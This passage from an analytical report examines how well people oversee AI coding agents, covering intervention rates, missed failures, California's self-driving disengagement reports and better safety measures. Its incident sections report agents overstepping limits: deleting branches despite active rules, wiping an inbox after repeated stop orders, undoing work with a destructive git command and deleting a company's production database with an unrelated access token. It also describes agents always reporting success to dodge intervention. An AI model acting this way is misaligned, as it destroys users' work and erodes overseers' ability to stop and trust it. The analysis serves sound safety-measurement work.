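The fourfold difference is less reliable than it looks. A Semgrep warning marks a suspicious pattern, not a proven weakness, and a developer may have seen the problem and judged it harmless, as Ines did with the duplicate function. A third of the warnings came from a single rule, which flags automated GitHub workflows that refer to an outside component by a label its owner could later point at different code. New projects often set up such workflows, so if people use vibe coding more for new projects, this could account for some of the difference.

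Commit size may also affect the warning rate. Over all commits, the rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people alone. Vibe coding accounts for 41% of sessions but, if that average gives every line equal weight, at most about 6% of the added lines. In that case, the other commits must be much larger. If some of them added big data files or copied libraries, those lines would have lowered the warning rate without making the hand-written code any safer.

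Semgrep wouldn't flag Ines's doubled hour, because splitting a day into hours isn't a security risk. For ordinary bugs, researchers can work backwards from the repair. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identifies repairs by words such as "fix" and "crash" in commit messages, then uses a standard algorithm called SZZ to find the earlier commits that last changed the repaired lines. If Ines corrects the faulty line in November, SZZ should lead back to the commit from her session. The commit identifier in her event records should then lead to the turn in which the agent wrote the line. SZZ works less well when the agent left something out, because a repair that only adds lines has no earlier version of them to trace.

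*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a simpler version of the method on more than 60 million bug-fix commits. It checks whether an agent made the commit just before a person's bug fix in the same file. If Claude Code made 20% of a project's commits, its expected share of those preceding commits would also be about 20%. Its actual share was a third of the expected share, which would be about 7% in this example. For two other coding agents, OpenHands and Aider, the actual shares were 0.38 and 0.56 times the expected share.

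This is weak evidence against the view that agents generally write buggier code than people. The measure counts only bugs that people fixed, so an agent that repairs its own mistakes first would look very reliable, and 55% of Claude Code's own commits contain bug-fix words. People may also edit agent-written files less often, which would leave more of the bugs in them unfixed.

The security warnings and the bug fixes don't necessarily conflict, because a crash usually gets noticed and repaired, while an insecure setting can stay in the code for years without causing trouble. Tracing damage therefore works best for failures that eventually disrupt something, and only after the damage has occurred. In several public incidents, people discovered the damage too late to prevent it.

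### Which failures people miss most

People are good at catching failures that produce an obvious signal. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers readily identified faults when the checks failed. The failures that most often get through are probably in work that looks finished and passes the available tests but breaks an untested requirement. Programmers missed 61% of such defects, although they had better conditions than most real reviewers: small functions, the requirements at hand, and a warning that the checks were incomplete.

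In Anthropic's experiment, people missed an even larger share of the dangerous commands (86%). But such commands are much rarer than ordinary coding faults, and an automated check now handles most of them for many users. Missed dangerous commands are therefore probably a small part of all missed failures, though they may cause a large part of the serious harm.

How often people miss a failure is hardest to judge when its effects are out of sight, as with leaked data or a disabled security control. When Mittal and colleagues showed experienced users descriptions of failures, only 1 of 14 people said an agent had exposed information in their own work, and 5 of 17 said one had bypassed a security control. By contrast, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence. Leaks may be rare, but people whose agents leaked data without their knowledge would also answer that it had never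 happened. Across the 23 categories, people reported more experience of the failures they considered easier to notice, which is consistent with leaks going unnoticed but doesn't prove it.

In long runs, people probably miss more failures of every kind, because there is more to check and less time to check it. The programmers who fixed a silent defect spent about 11 minutes on one small function, including the time to prompt the agent and make the repair. At that pace, reviewing a hundred functions that an agent wrote overnight would take about 18 hours.

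## What happens after a person steps in

A person who notices a failure still has to stop the agent and then repair whatever it has already done. Any of these steps can fail, but a log that only counts interventions doesn't show whether they worked. This may not matter much in ordinary coding sessions, because where the chat shows a resolution, the agent has usually fixed the fault after the developer objected. Evidence about worse cases comes from incident reports, which are detailed but don't show how often such cases occur.

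### Thirty incidents

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public GitHub issues about three coding agents: Claude Code (14 episodes), OpenAI's Codex (12) and Google's Gemini CLI (4). In each one, either the agent crossed a limit the person had relied on, or a control for stopping the agent or recovering its work failed.

Half the episodes came from a first search that returned 137 issues. Yan read 16 of them closely, without recording why those 16 were chosen, and 13 qualified. For the other half, a script ranked 1,161 issues by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation about control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read digests of the 90 highest-ranked new issues and kept 15. Yan was still finding new families of technical fault in the last 30 digests, five in all, so a longer search would probably have found more.

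These cases can show how people lose control of an agent, but not how often this happens. People rarely file a bug report after stopping an agent without trouble, and the ranking favoured well-documented incidents. Yan also did all the coding.

Nine people noticed the problem during the action, 5 noticed after it but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. Nobody reported noticing before the action began, but the way cases were selected almost guarantees this, because someone who refuses a dangerous command at a permission prompt has no incident to report.

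Intervening fully contained the problem in 6 episodes, partly contained it in 8 and failed to contain it in 8. In 5 other episodes the person didn't try to contain it, and in 3 the result is unknown. Among the 22 attempts with a known result, the success rate is 27% if only full containment counts and 64% if partial containment counts too. Neither figure estimates how well interventions work in general. A team has to decide whether partial containment counts as success before it calculates a rate from its own logs.

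### Limits that covered less than people thought

Yan compared the limit each person relied on with what the software enforced, and found four kinds of gap.

| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when Claude Code opened files with one particular tool. It used shell commands instead and corrupted a file. |
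| Unseen capability: the person didn't know that the agent or tool could do this | 5 | The software gave the model the user's sign-in email address, which ended up in ten commits. |
| Soft instruction treated as hard: the person relied on a written request as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user told Gemini CLI to delete only old notes and to show them first. It deleted thousands of current ones. |
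| Broken hard control: the person understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, then deleted a branch twice despite them. |

More reliable controls would have prevented few of these incidents, since most of the controls worked as their developers had built them. The line between broken controls and unclear enforcement is debatable, though. In Codex Desktop, a hidden setting for each task overrode the full-access setting and blocked deletions that the user had authorised. Yan classes this as unclear enforcement, but a user could reasonably call it broken.

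A log that copies the permission settings would have listed all 14 rules as active when the agent deleted the branch. To explain the failure, an analyst would need a record of whether the software checked the rules before running that command.

### Stopping the agent

In one of Yan's cases, a Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits nobody had asked for and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then ran `git checkout` to undo its edits without checking for uncommitted work. Used this way, the command replaces files with an earlier saved version, so it can also erase changes the person has made since the last commit. The only evidence for this case is the user's own account.

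If the agent had halted, the person could have examined the unwanted edits and undone them selectively. But a typed word is a message to the model, which still selects the next action. The model presumably treated the objection to the edits as a request to remove them. A key that cancels the turn avoids this because the software ends the turn before the model can select another action. A log of interventions would show an order to stop and a prompt halt, so the episode would look like a success unless the analyst also read the next command.

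A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics (how can an AI Panic)*, describes another agent that destroyed uncommitted work when it used the same command to undo its own bad code.

Stopping an agent can also destroy useful work. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains of repeatedly losing important work because the stop button rolled back everything the agent had done, including good edits. *Stopping agent reverts changes* reports that some changes vanished after a stop, which made it hard to tell which ones remained. Both are individual complaints, and Cursor may have changed this behaviour since.

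In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, couldn't get an agent to stop. The agent, OpenClaw, was open-source, ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. Fortune (2026) reports that she had tested it on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation (replace earlier messages with a summary to free up space). Yue says her instruction was lost in the process.

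At 6:00 p.m. a Meta AI director asked her agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. In a post quoted by Fortune, she said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

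The program's code suggests why her messages failed. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before this change, a message halted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched, although "stop" by itself probably would have. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The notes for test version 2026.2.24, from the day after Yue's post, also list "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention her, but the new phrases match all three of her orders word for word.

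Even the right stop phrase may not end everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives a separate command for ending background processes, and the user has to ask the agent to run it. By default, other messages sent during a run only steer the agent, and OpenClaw delivers them after the current tool calls finish. If one of those calls is a loop that empties an inbox, the message may arrive too late to stop it.

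A log of Yue's chat would include her three orders to stop, which had no effect, but might not include the intervention that worked, because she made it outside the chat.

### Recovering the work

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop the agent.

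Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

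Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the data was recoverable. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had connected with Crane. Counted from Crane's first alert, it took well over a day.

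Railway keeps extra backups offsite in case of disasters. But its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer who had lost a volume through that API on 13 April asked about recovery, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Crane therefore had good reason to start rebuilding by hand.

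Several people in Yan's cases also struggled to tell which version of their work was the right one. The owner of the file that Claude Code corrupted noticed only days later, after it had gone into version control and the backups, so restoring from backup brought the corruption back. In a group of Codex Desktop reports, resuming an interrupted task displayed an old history, although the later work was still on disk, so people risked redoing that work. Yan traced this to a usage figure stored as a decimal, which the program couldn't read. OpenAI's developers merged a fix that prevents new cases but doesn't repair histories that are already stuck.

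Retrying can do further damage. In another Codex case, one component reported an error after a different component had already completed the change, and a retry created duplicate work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between a saved state and one that is fit to resume from. If an agent saves an approved document and then an edit that fails a check, it may need to go back to the approved version.

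### What to record after an intervention

The event record for Ines's interruption has a single field for the outcome. Four fields would cover the ways in which these interventions failed.

| Field | What to record | Ines's interruption at 9:31 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the first attempt to stop the agent to its last action | Less than a second |
| State left behind | Which actions finished, which the software cancelled, and what is still running | Columns still in the wrong order, test command cancelled, nothing running |
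| Work lost | Work destroyed by the agent, the stop or the repair, and the time people spent rebuilding it | One unfinished test |
| Recurrence | Whether the same failure happened again within a fixed period or number of tasks | Not by the 11:00 merge |

Time to halt should include background processes and subagents, because they may continue after the main agent stops. The record should also include when the harmful action began, to show whether anyone could realistically have stopped it. Time to halt isn't meaningful in the PocketOS case because the deletion finished before anyone could react. In Yue's case, it was at least about two minutes from her first order.

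It's best to record the state before anyone starts repairing it. An agent can accept a correction and still leave part of the old task in place. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user asks a web agent to compare walking and driving times, then changes the starting point during the run. The agent has to edit the starting point on the map page and recalculate the route before it answers. If the log contains only the agent's acknowledgement, a reader can't tell whether the agent took those steps.

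When a person stops an agent, some of the work this discards is still useful. Zhang (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to keep an existing interface and change only the code behind it. The instruction makes the old plan obsolete, but what the model has already processed about the repository is still useful. Repairs can also destroy work. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user reports that the undo function had no visible effect and that restoring the files from Git lost uncommitted changes.

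Under recurrence, the team should note what it changed after the failure. LatestLY reports that Yue's agent saved a new "hard rule" in its memory against acting without approval, but this is another written instruction, like the one it had just broken. People in Yan's cases tended to move towards mechanisms they could inspect, such as a script that checks every write by a subagent before it runs. Railway added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The team should record the agent's explanation of its own mistake in a separate field, because it is weak evidence of the cause. Yue's agent said it had remembered her original rule and violated it, but Yue thinks compaction had removed the rule.

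If a failure hasn't recurred, the agent may have faced few similar tasks since, so the record should include the number of those tasks. An agent that makes a certain mistake in one of every 20 such tasks has about a 60% chance of getting through the next ten without repeating it, even if nobody fixes the cause.

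## Using the intervention rate as a safety measure

The intervention rate can fall because the agent has improved and people have less to correct, or because people have stopped paying attention. The log looks much the same in both cases, so a falling rate alone doesn't show that the agent goes wrong less often. The rate is still attractive as a safety measure because any team with logs can calculate it.

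### What goes into the rate

A simple formula separates the possible causes of a fall:

*r* = *f* × *d* + *n*

Here *r* is the number of interventions per 100 turns, *f* is the number of failures per 100 turns, *d* is the share of those failures that people notice and act on, and *n* is the number of interventions for other reasons, such as a change of mind or a planned takeover. In the first section's formula, *n* meant the share of failures that people notice. The formula here assumes one intervention per noticed failure, although some failures take several corrections.

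Suppose a team's agent fails 10 times per 100 turns in spring. The team intervenes in half of those failures and 4 more times for other reasons, so the intervention rate is 9 per 100 turns. By autumn the rate has dropped to 5. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Failures (*f*) | Share acted on (*d*) | Other interventions (*n*) | Rate (*r*) | Failures nobody acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
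| Spring | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Autumn, people pay less attention | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Autumn, the agent has improved | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The two autumn rows have the same intervention rate, but four times as many failures get through in one as in the other.

Sorting the interventions by cause doesn't solve the problem. It removes *n* and leaves *f* × *d*, the number of failures that people responded to. This is only a minimum for the number of failures, and it falls from 5 to 2 when people pay less attention. A chart of interventions caused by failures would therefore show a 60% improvement even though the agent hadn't changed.

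The rate can also rise when oversight improves. If the team in spring adopted a tool for reviewing changes that raised *d* to 0.8, the rate would rise from 9 to 12, while the failures that get through would fall from 5 to 2.

*f* and *d* may well fall together, because people watch an agent less closely as it improves. If *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of failures that people miss rises from 50% to 80%. The agent then has to fail 37.5% less often to keep the number of missed failures constant.

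### Two reported improvements

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are fairly good evidence for reading a falling intervention rate as progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had merely stopped checking, there would be no obvious reason for the agent to succeed more often.

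When a success rate doubles, the drop in failures depends on the starting rate. A rise from 20% to 40% cuts failed tasks by a quarter, while a rise from 40% to 80% cuts them by two thirds. Anthropic's post doesn't give the starting rate. If success rose from 28% to 56%, failed tasks would have fallen by 39%, as much as interventions did, so better agents could plausibly explain the whole fall in interventions. However, the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so the two can't be matched exactly.

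A bigger problem for safety is that Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. A model reading a session can detect a failing test or an annoyed user, but a fault that nobody noticed may leave no sign. Ines's session would probably count as a success despite the doubled hour. A session with fewer complaints also looks more successful, so less attentive users could in principle improve both figures. The post also doesn't define an intervention, so it isn't clear whether answering the agent's question counts.

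Anthropic sees the figures as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The figures are good evidence that the agent became more useful to Anthropic's staff. But the case for giving it more autonomy also depends on how many failures people missed, which neither figure measures.

A change of settings can affect the figures much more, even if the agent stays the same. Vorwerck reported a ninefold increase in how long Claude Code works between interruptions, and this increase followed a change to the default permission mode. "Interruption" here seems to include permission prompts, which this report counts separately.

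Suppose an agent stops nine times in an hour, eight times for permission and once with a question. If an automated check replaces the permission prompts, the agent works nine times longer between stops while taking the same actions. At the usual refusal rate of 3%, people would have refused about one of those prompts every four hours. The change makes the agent safer only if the automated check stops more harmful actions than those refusals did. The planted-command experiment suggests that it does, but the longer time between stops isn't evidence either way.

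### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide a longer test of the idea, because for over a decade California required companies to report their test cars' mileage and "disengagements" once a year. A disengagement meant that the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. But the rule didn't define "immediate" or "safe operation", as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out, so companies had to interpret those terms themselves.

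Companies' reports varied from the start. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of the first reports, covers September 2014 to November 2015. Tesla reported no disengagements in that period and supplied no other data. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact figures for how quickly their drivers took control, while other companies gave only upper limits, such as one second. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers later left out driver takeovers they considered unnecessary. A company could also lower its disengagement rate by changing the threshold at which its cars handed over control by themselves.

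Even honest counts were hard to compare. In 2019, Waymo recorded 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,182 miles, a figure that *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* takes from the state's data. Judging whether this rate was good would require knowing where the cars drove. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for motorways and city streets.

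Where a company tests its cars can affect its disengagement rate more than the quality of the cars does. Suppose two companies test identical cars that average one disengagement every 20,000 miles on motorways and one every 2,000 miles in cities. One company does 90% of its driving on motorways and the other does 90% in cities. Over 100,000 miles, the first would report about 10 disengagements and the second about 46.

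*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that without information about time and place, the reports often can't be used to compare the safety of different systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a general problem with data collected for monitoring but used for comparison. They ask whether the recorded event reflects the ability in question, whether the systems had similar opportunities to fail and worked in similar conditions, and whether everyone recorded events the same way.

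Two teams comparing their agents' intervention rates would run into all of these problems. One team might work on a new website and the other on an old payments system. One might correct the agent in the chat, where the log records it, while the other might make edits that the log doesn't record.

The state never claimed that the figures could be used to compare companies. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last annual reports, describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles but left out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need before they can charge passengers.

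### What California requires now

In April 2026, California adopted rules that abolished the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. In terms of the formula, companies had been reporting *f* × *d* and much of *n* as one number. Commenters had also asked for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine takeovers.

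Companies testing cars now have to report several separate things:

- system failures in which a test driver took over, with the cause, time and place
- cases in which a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to move or retrieve it
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- collisions
- miles driven in autonomous mode, listed for each vehicle

Under the California DMV rules, a company has to report a system failure even if its simulations predict that the car would have coped without a takeover. But the failure appears in the company's report only if the driver took over, so the count still depends on the driver's attention.

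Hard braking avoids this problem because a computer can detect it. Braking counts as hard when the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A similar list for coding agents could include deleting files outside the project, changing rows in a live database and reversing a deployment. Some of these events would be harmless, but their number wouldn't fall just because people had stopped looking.

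The reports on stuck cars include how long the car was stuck and whether it was in the way of an emergency vehicle, which helps distinguish a minor nuisance from a dangerous obstruction.

The national crash database, which dates from 2021, still doesn't include mileage. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily but other companies don't, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for those companies.

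### Calls for remote help

A driverless car has no test driver, but it can ask a remote worker for advice. These requests are more like an agent's questions than a person's interruptions. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

In their replies, the companies raised some of the same objections as this section. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility warned that such numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding its system's performance, since the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. It added that requests per mile had fallen. These objections are better reasons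 to publish the figures with definitions and mileage than to withhold them.

Staffing figures don't show how often remote workers help the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week. That allows at most about 10 seconds of a worker's time per mile. Since a typical exchange lasts only seconds, workers could be helping about once a mile or almost never.

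Remote help can also cause a failure. The senator's report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. An intervention count would include this exchange along with the helpful ones.

An average rate is also a poor guide to how many people a team needs on duty. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A team running twenty agents overnight could face a smaller version of this problem if a shared service fails and all the agents stop with questions at once.

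### Four better measures

A team that wants to know whether its agents are getting safer could replace the single rate with four measures.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant known failures and count how many people or automated checks stop | The planted failures may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Severe harm per session | Examine a random sample of finished sessions, then add damage that comes to light later | Severe harm is rare, so the sample has to be large |
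| Time to detection | Record when each failure began and when someone noticed it | Failures that nobody has found yet have no detection time |
| Interventions by severity | Grade what would probably have happened without the intervention | The grade depends on a guess about events that didn't happen |

Once a team has estimated the catch rate, *d*, it can calculate the failure rate as *f* = (*r* − *n*) / *d*. For the autumn when supervision was inattentive, this gives (5 − 3) / 0.2, or 10 failures per 100 turns, which correctly shows that the agent hasn't improved.

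A small test gives only a rough estimate. If people caught 4 of 20 planted failures, the number of failures could be between 5 and 35. The team should also record how many harmless actions people or the automated check stopped.

Severe harm per session is closest to what most people mean by safety, because it counts the harm that oversight didn't stop. Teams need a written scale for it, or the meaning of "severe" will drift. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale for how explicitly the user asked for the action separates the agent's mistakes from harm the user requested. Teams whose sessions vary widely in length should also calculate harm per hour of agent work.

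Time to detection matters because many failures are easy to fix within minutes but hard to fix after a month. A simple average is misleading because it leaves out the failures nobody found. Suppose a team plants ten failures, and people find four within an hour and two more within a week. The average would cover only those six. It's better to report that people found 40% within an hour and 60% within a week.

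Grading interventions by severity shows which kinds have become less common. In the invented example, the 9 interventions in spring might consist of 1 that prevented severe harm, 4 that corrected minor faults and 4 that were unrelated to any failure. If the 5 in autumn are split 1, 1 and 3, people are still stopping some severe failures but leaving more minor ones uncorrected, which might be a sensible use of their time. If the severe ones disappear, the team should check whether the agent has stopped causing them or people have stopped noticing them.

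Each intervention's grade has to reflect the harm it prevented. Otherwise, a command that someone stopped just before it deleted a database would count as harmless. Routine decisions also need their own category, much as the materials study separated one-time fixes from the oversight that every project needs.

### The trouble with flagged sessions

Anthropic tried to measure severe harm by comparing flagged sessions. It found serious unrequested harm, defined as at least 7 on the severity scale, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity threshold it tested.

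The sample is a bigger concern because it came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and the post doesn't report how often the safety systems flag each kind of session.

Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and the systems flag 1% of the manual ones. The table shows how many harmful sessions they would find in each mode at different flag rates for automatic sessions.

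| Share of automatic sessions flagged | Harmful sessions found, manual | Harmful sessions found, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63 | 12 |
| 1% | 63 | 24 |
| 2.6% | 63 | 62 |
| 5% | 63 | 120 |

Automatic mode looks much safer in the first two rows, about the same in the third and worse in the last. The flagging rates could easily differ between modes. Sessions in automatic mode tend to run longer, which gives the systems more actions to flag. If the systems also flag attempts that the automated check blocked, the flagged group would include many automatic sessions in which nothing harmful happened.

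Harmful sessions that the systems never flagged are missing. Suppose the systems flag 1% of sessions, and 5% of those contain severe harm, compared with 0.1% of the rest. About two thirds of the sessions with severe harm would then be unflagged, because unflagged sessions make up 99% of the total. If the systems recognise harm better in one mode than in the other, the comparison between modes is biased even when the flagging rates are equal.

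People in "manual approval" sessions may also not have seen every action before it ran. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. If the comparison counted their sessions as manual, some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt.

The comparison is still useful. It is consistent with the planted-command experiment, and these biases would have to be fairly large to cancel a gap of 2.6 to 1. But it can't show that automatic mode cuts serious harm by more than half. To show that, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of sessions from each mode, including unflagged ones, without telling the grader which mode each came from.

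Assigning the mode at random would also control for differences between users. Meta did this when it tested software that reduced engineers' interventions. But a team that counted only interventions in a random trial still couldn't separate *f* from *d*.

### How many clean sessions are enough

If a team examines a sample of sessions and finds no severe harm, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the true rate could still be. With no cases in *N* independent sessions, the team can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*N*. Ruling out a rate of 2% therefore takes 150 sessions without severe harm.

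The rule comes from calculating how likely a clean record would be if the agent were dangerous. If 2% of sessions involved severe harm, the chance of 150 clean sessions in a row would be 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. In general, if severe harm occurs at a rate *p* per session, the chance of *N* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *N* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

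This assumes that sessions that look clean are clean. If reviewers find only a share *d* of the harm, the team needs about 3/(*p* × *d*) sessions.

| Rate to rule out | Sessions needed if reviewers find all severe harm | Sessions needed if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed only that share of severe harm, ruling out a 2% rate of severe harm would take about 1,100 sessions.

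If the sample contains one harmful session, the team needs about 240 sessions in total to be 95% confident that the rate of harmful sessions is below 2%. Showing that one agent is safer than another takes far more sessions. A team needs about 2,300 with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1%.

The sessions also have to be independent and similar to the work the team cares about. Running the same nightly job 150 times is closer to repeating one observation than to collecting 150 separate ones. Similarly, 150 short bug fixes prove little about an overnight run. A team that starts one long run every night would need five months to collect 150, and it would probably have switched to a newer model by then.

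Almost no one can measure the rarest and worst harms by counting them. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that self-driving systems differ in severe outcomes. A team worried about losing its database will learn more from planting failures and limiting what the agent can delete than from waiting for a record free of incidents.

### When the rate becomes a target

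The intervention rate becomes less reliable once people have a reason to lower it. Making the agent fail less often takes skill and time, but anyone can lower *d* by checking less carefully. A developer can also lower *r* by fixing faults silently in an editor or by abandoning a bad session and starting another.

Something similar seems to have happened with self-driving cars. Kyle Vogt, then the technology chief of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that having to report interventions was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have coped. A company trying to lower its intervention rate would have a reason to discourage both habits. Vogt had a stake in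 this, because Cruise had to publish its figures.

Brad Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued that California's reporting rule could push companies to behave unsafely to improve a useless number. For example, a test driver might wait another second before taking over, to keep the count down. Templeton thought the state should measure how safe the testing was, not how good the prototypes were. In a later post, *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, he wrote that the cars were making mistakes, as one would expect of prototypes, but safety drivers were preventing nearly all accidents, which means that frequent takeovers were part of what made the testing safe.

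The same incentive could arise wherever a low intervention rate earns an agent more freedom. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, overrides help determine how much authority the incident agents get. If engineers became less attentive, they would override the agents less, and the agents might gain authority just when they are getting less supervision. An easy safeguard would be to plant a few failures before each increase in authority and check whether the engineers catch them.

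Companies that build agents can also lower the rate. An agent that never asks questions and always reports success gives people fewer occasions to step in. A company that rewarded its agents for avoiding interventions could end up with more convincing reports instead of better work.

It makes sense to keep tracking the intervention rate, since a sudden change is worth investigating, but not to reward people or agents for lowering it. The better measures can also be manipulated. A team under pressure to raise its catch rate could plant obvious failures, and one under pressure to show a reduction in severe harm could examine fewer sessions. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best data usually has an interest in the result, and they recommend publishing the definitions and letting outsiders repeat the analysis. Within a company, someone outside the team could choose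 the planted failures and grade the sessions. They would have to keep changing the failures, because people soon learn to recognise them.

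## Using intervention records to teach agents when to ask

Coding agents already pause on their own to ask questions. Training an agent on intervention records, so that it asks at the kinds of moments when people have had to step in, might improve its timing. Models can learn to ask better questions, but the best evidence for this comes from tasks in which researchers chose what information to leave out. Labels taken from real interventions are much less reliable.

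### How often agents stop themselves

Anthropic had Claude infer why it had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
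| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops would waste much of a long run. An agent that starts at 10 p.m. and discovers at 10:20 that it lacks a password may do nothing until morning. Checking the agent's access before the run would prevent many such stops.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, while people interrupted only slightly more often. Anthropic trains Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing instead of assuming. *Trustworthy agents* presents these results as a sign that the training works. But complex tasks usually take more steps, so an agent with a fixed chance of asking at each step would also ask more often per turn. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

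In Anthropic's data, Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-chat, where Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns and people interrupted 4.5%. They call the gap between the two studies surprising.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the stops were counted. Anthropic's reasons for stopping include offering a choice or requesting test results, which an agent can do in ordinary text at the end of a turn. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarifying stop is a call to a special tool that shows the user a list of options. If they counted only those calls, they missed every question Claude asked in plain text.

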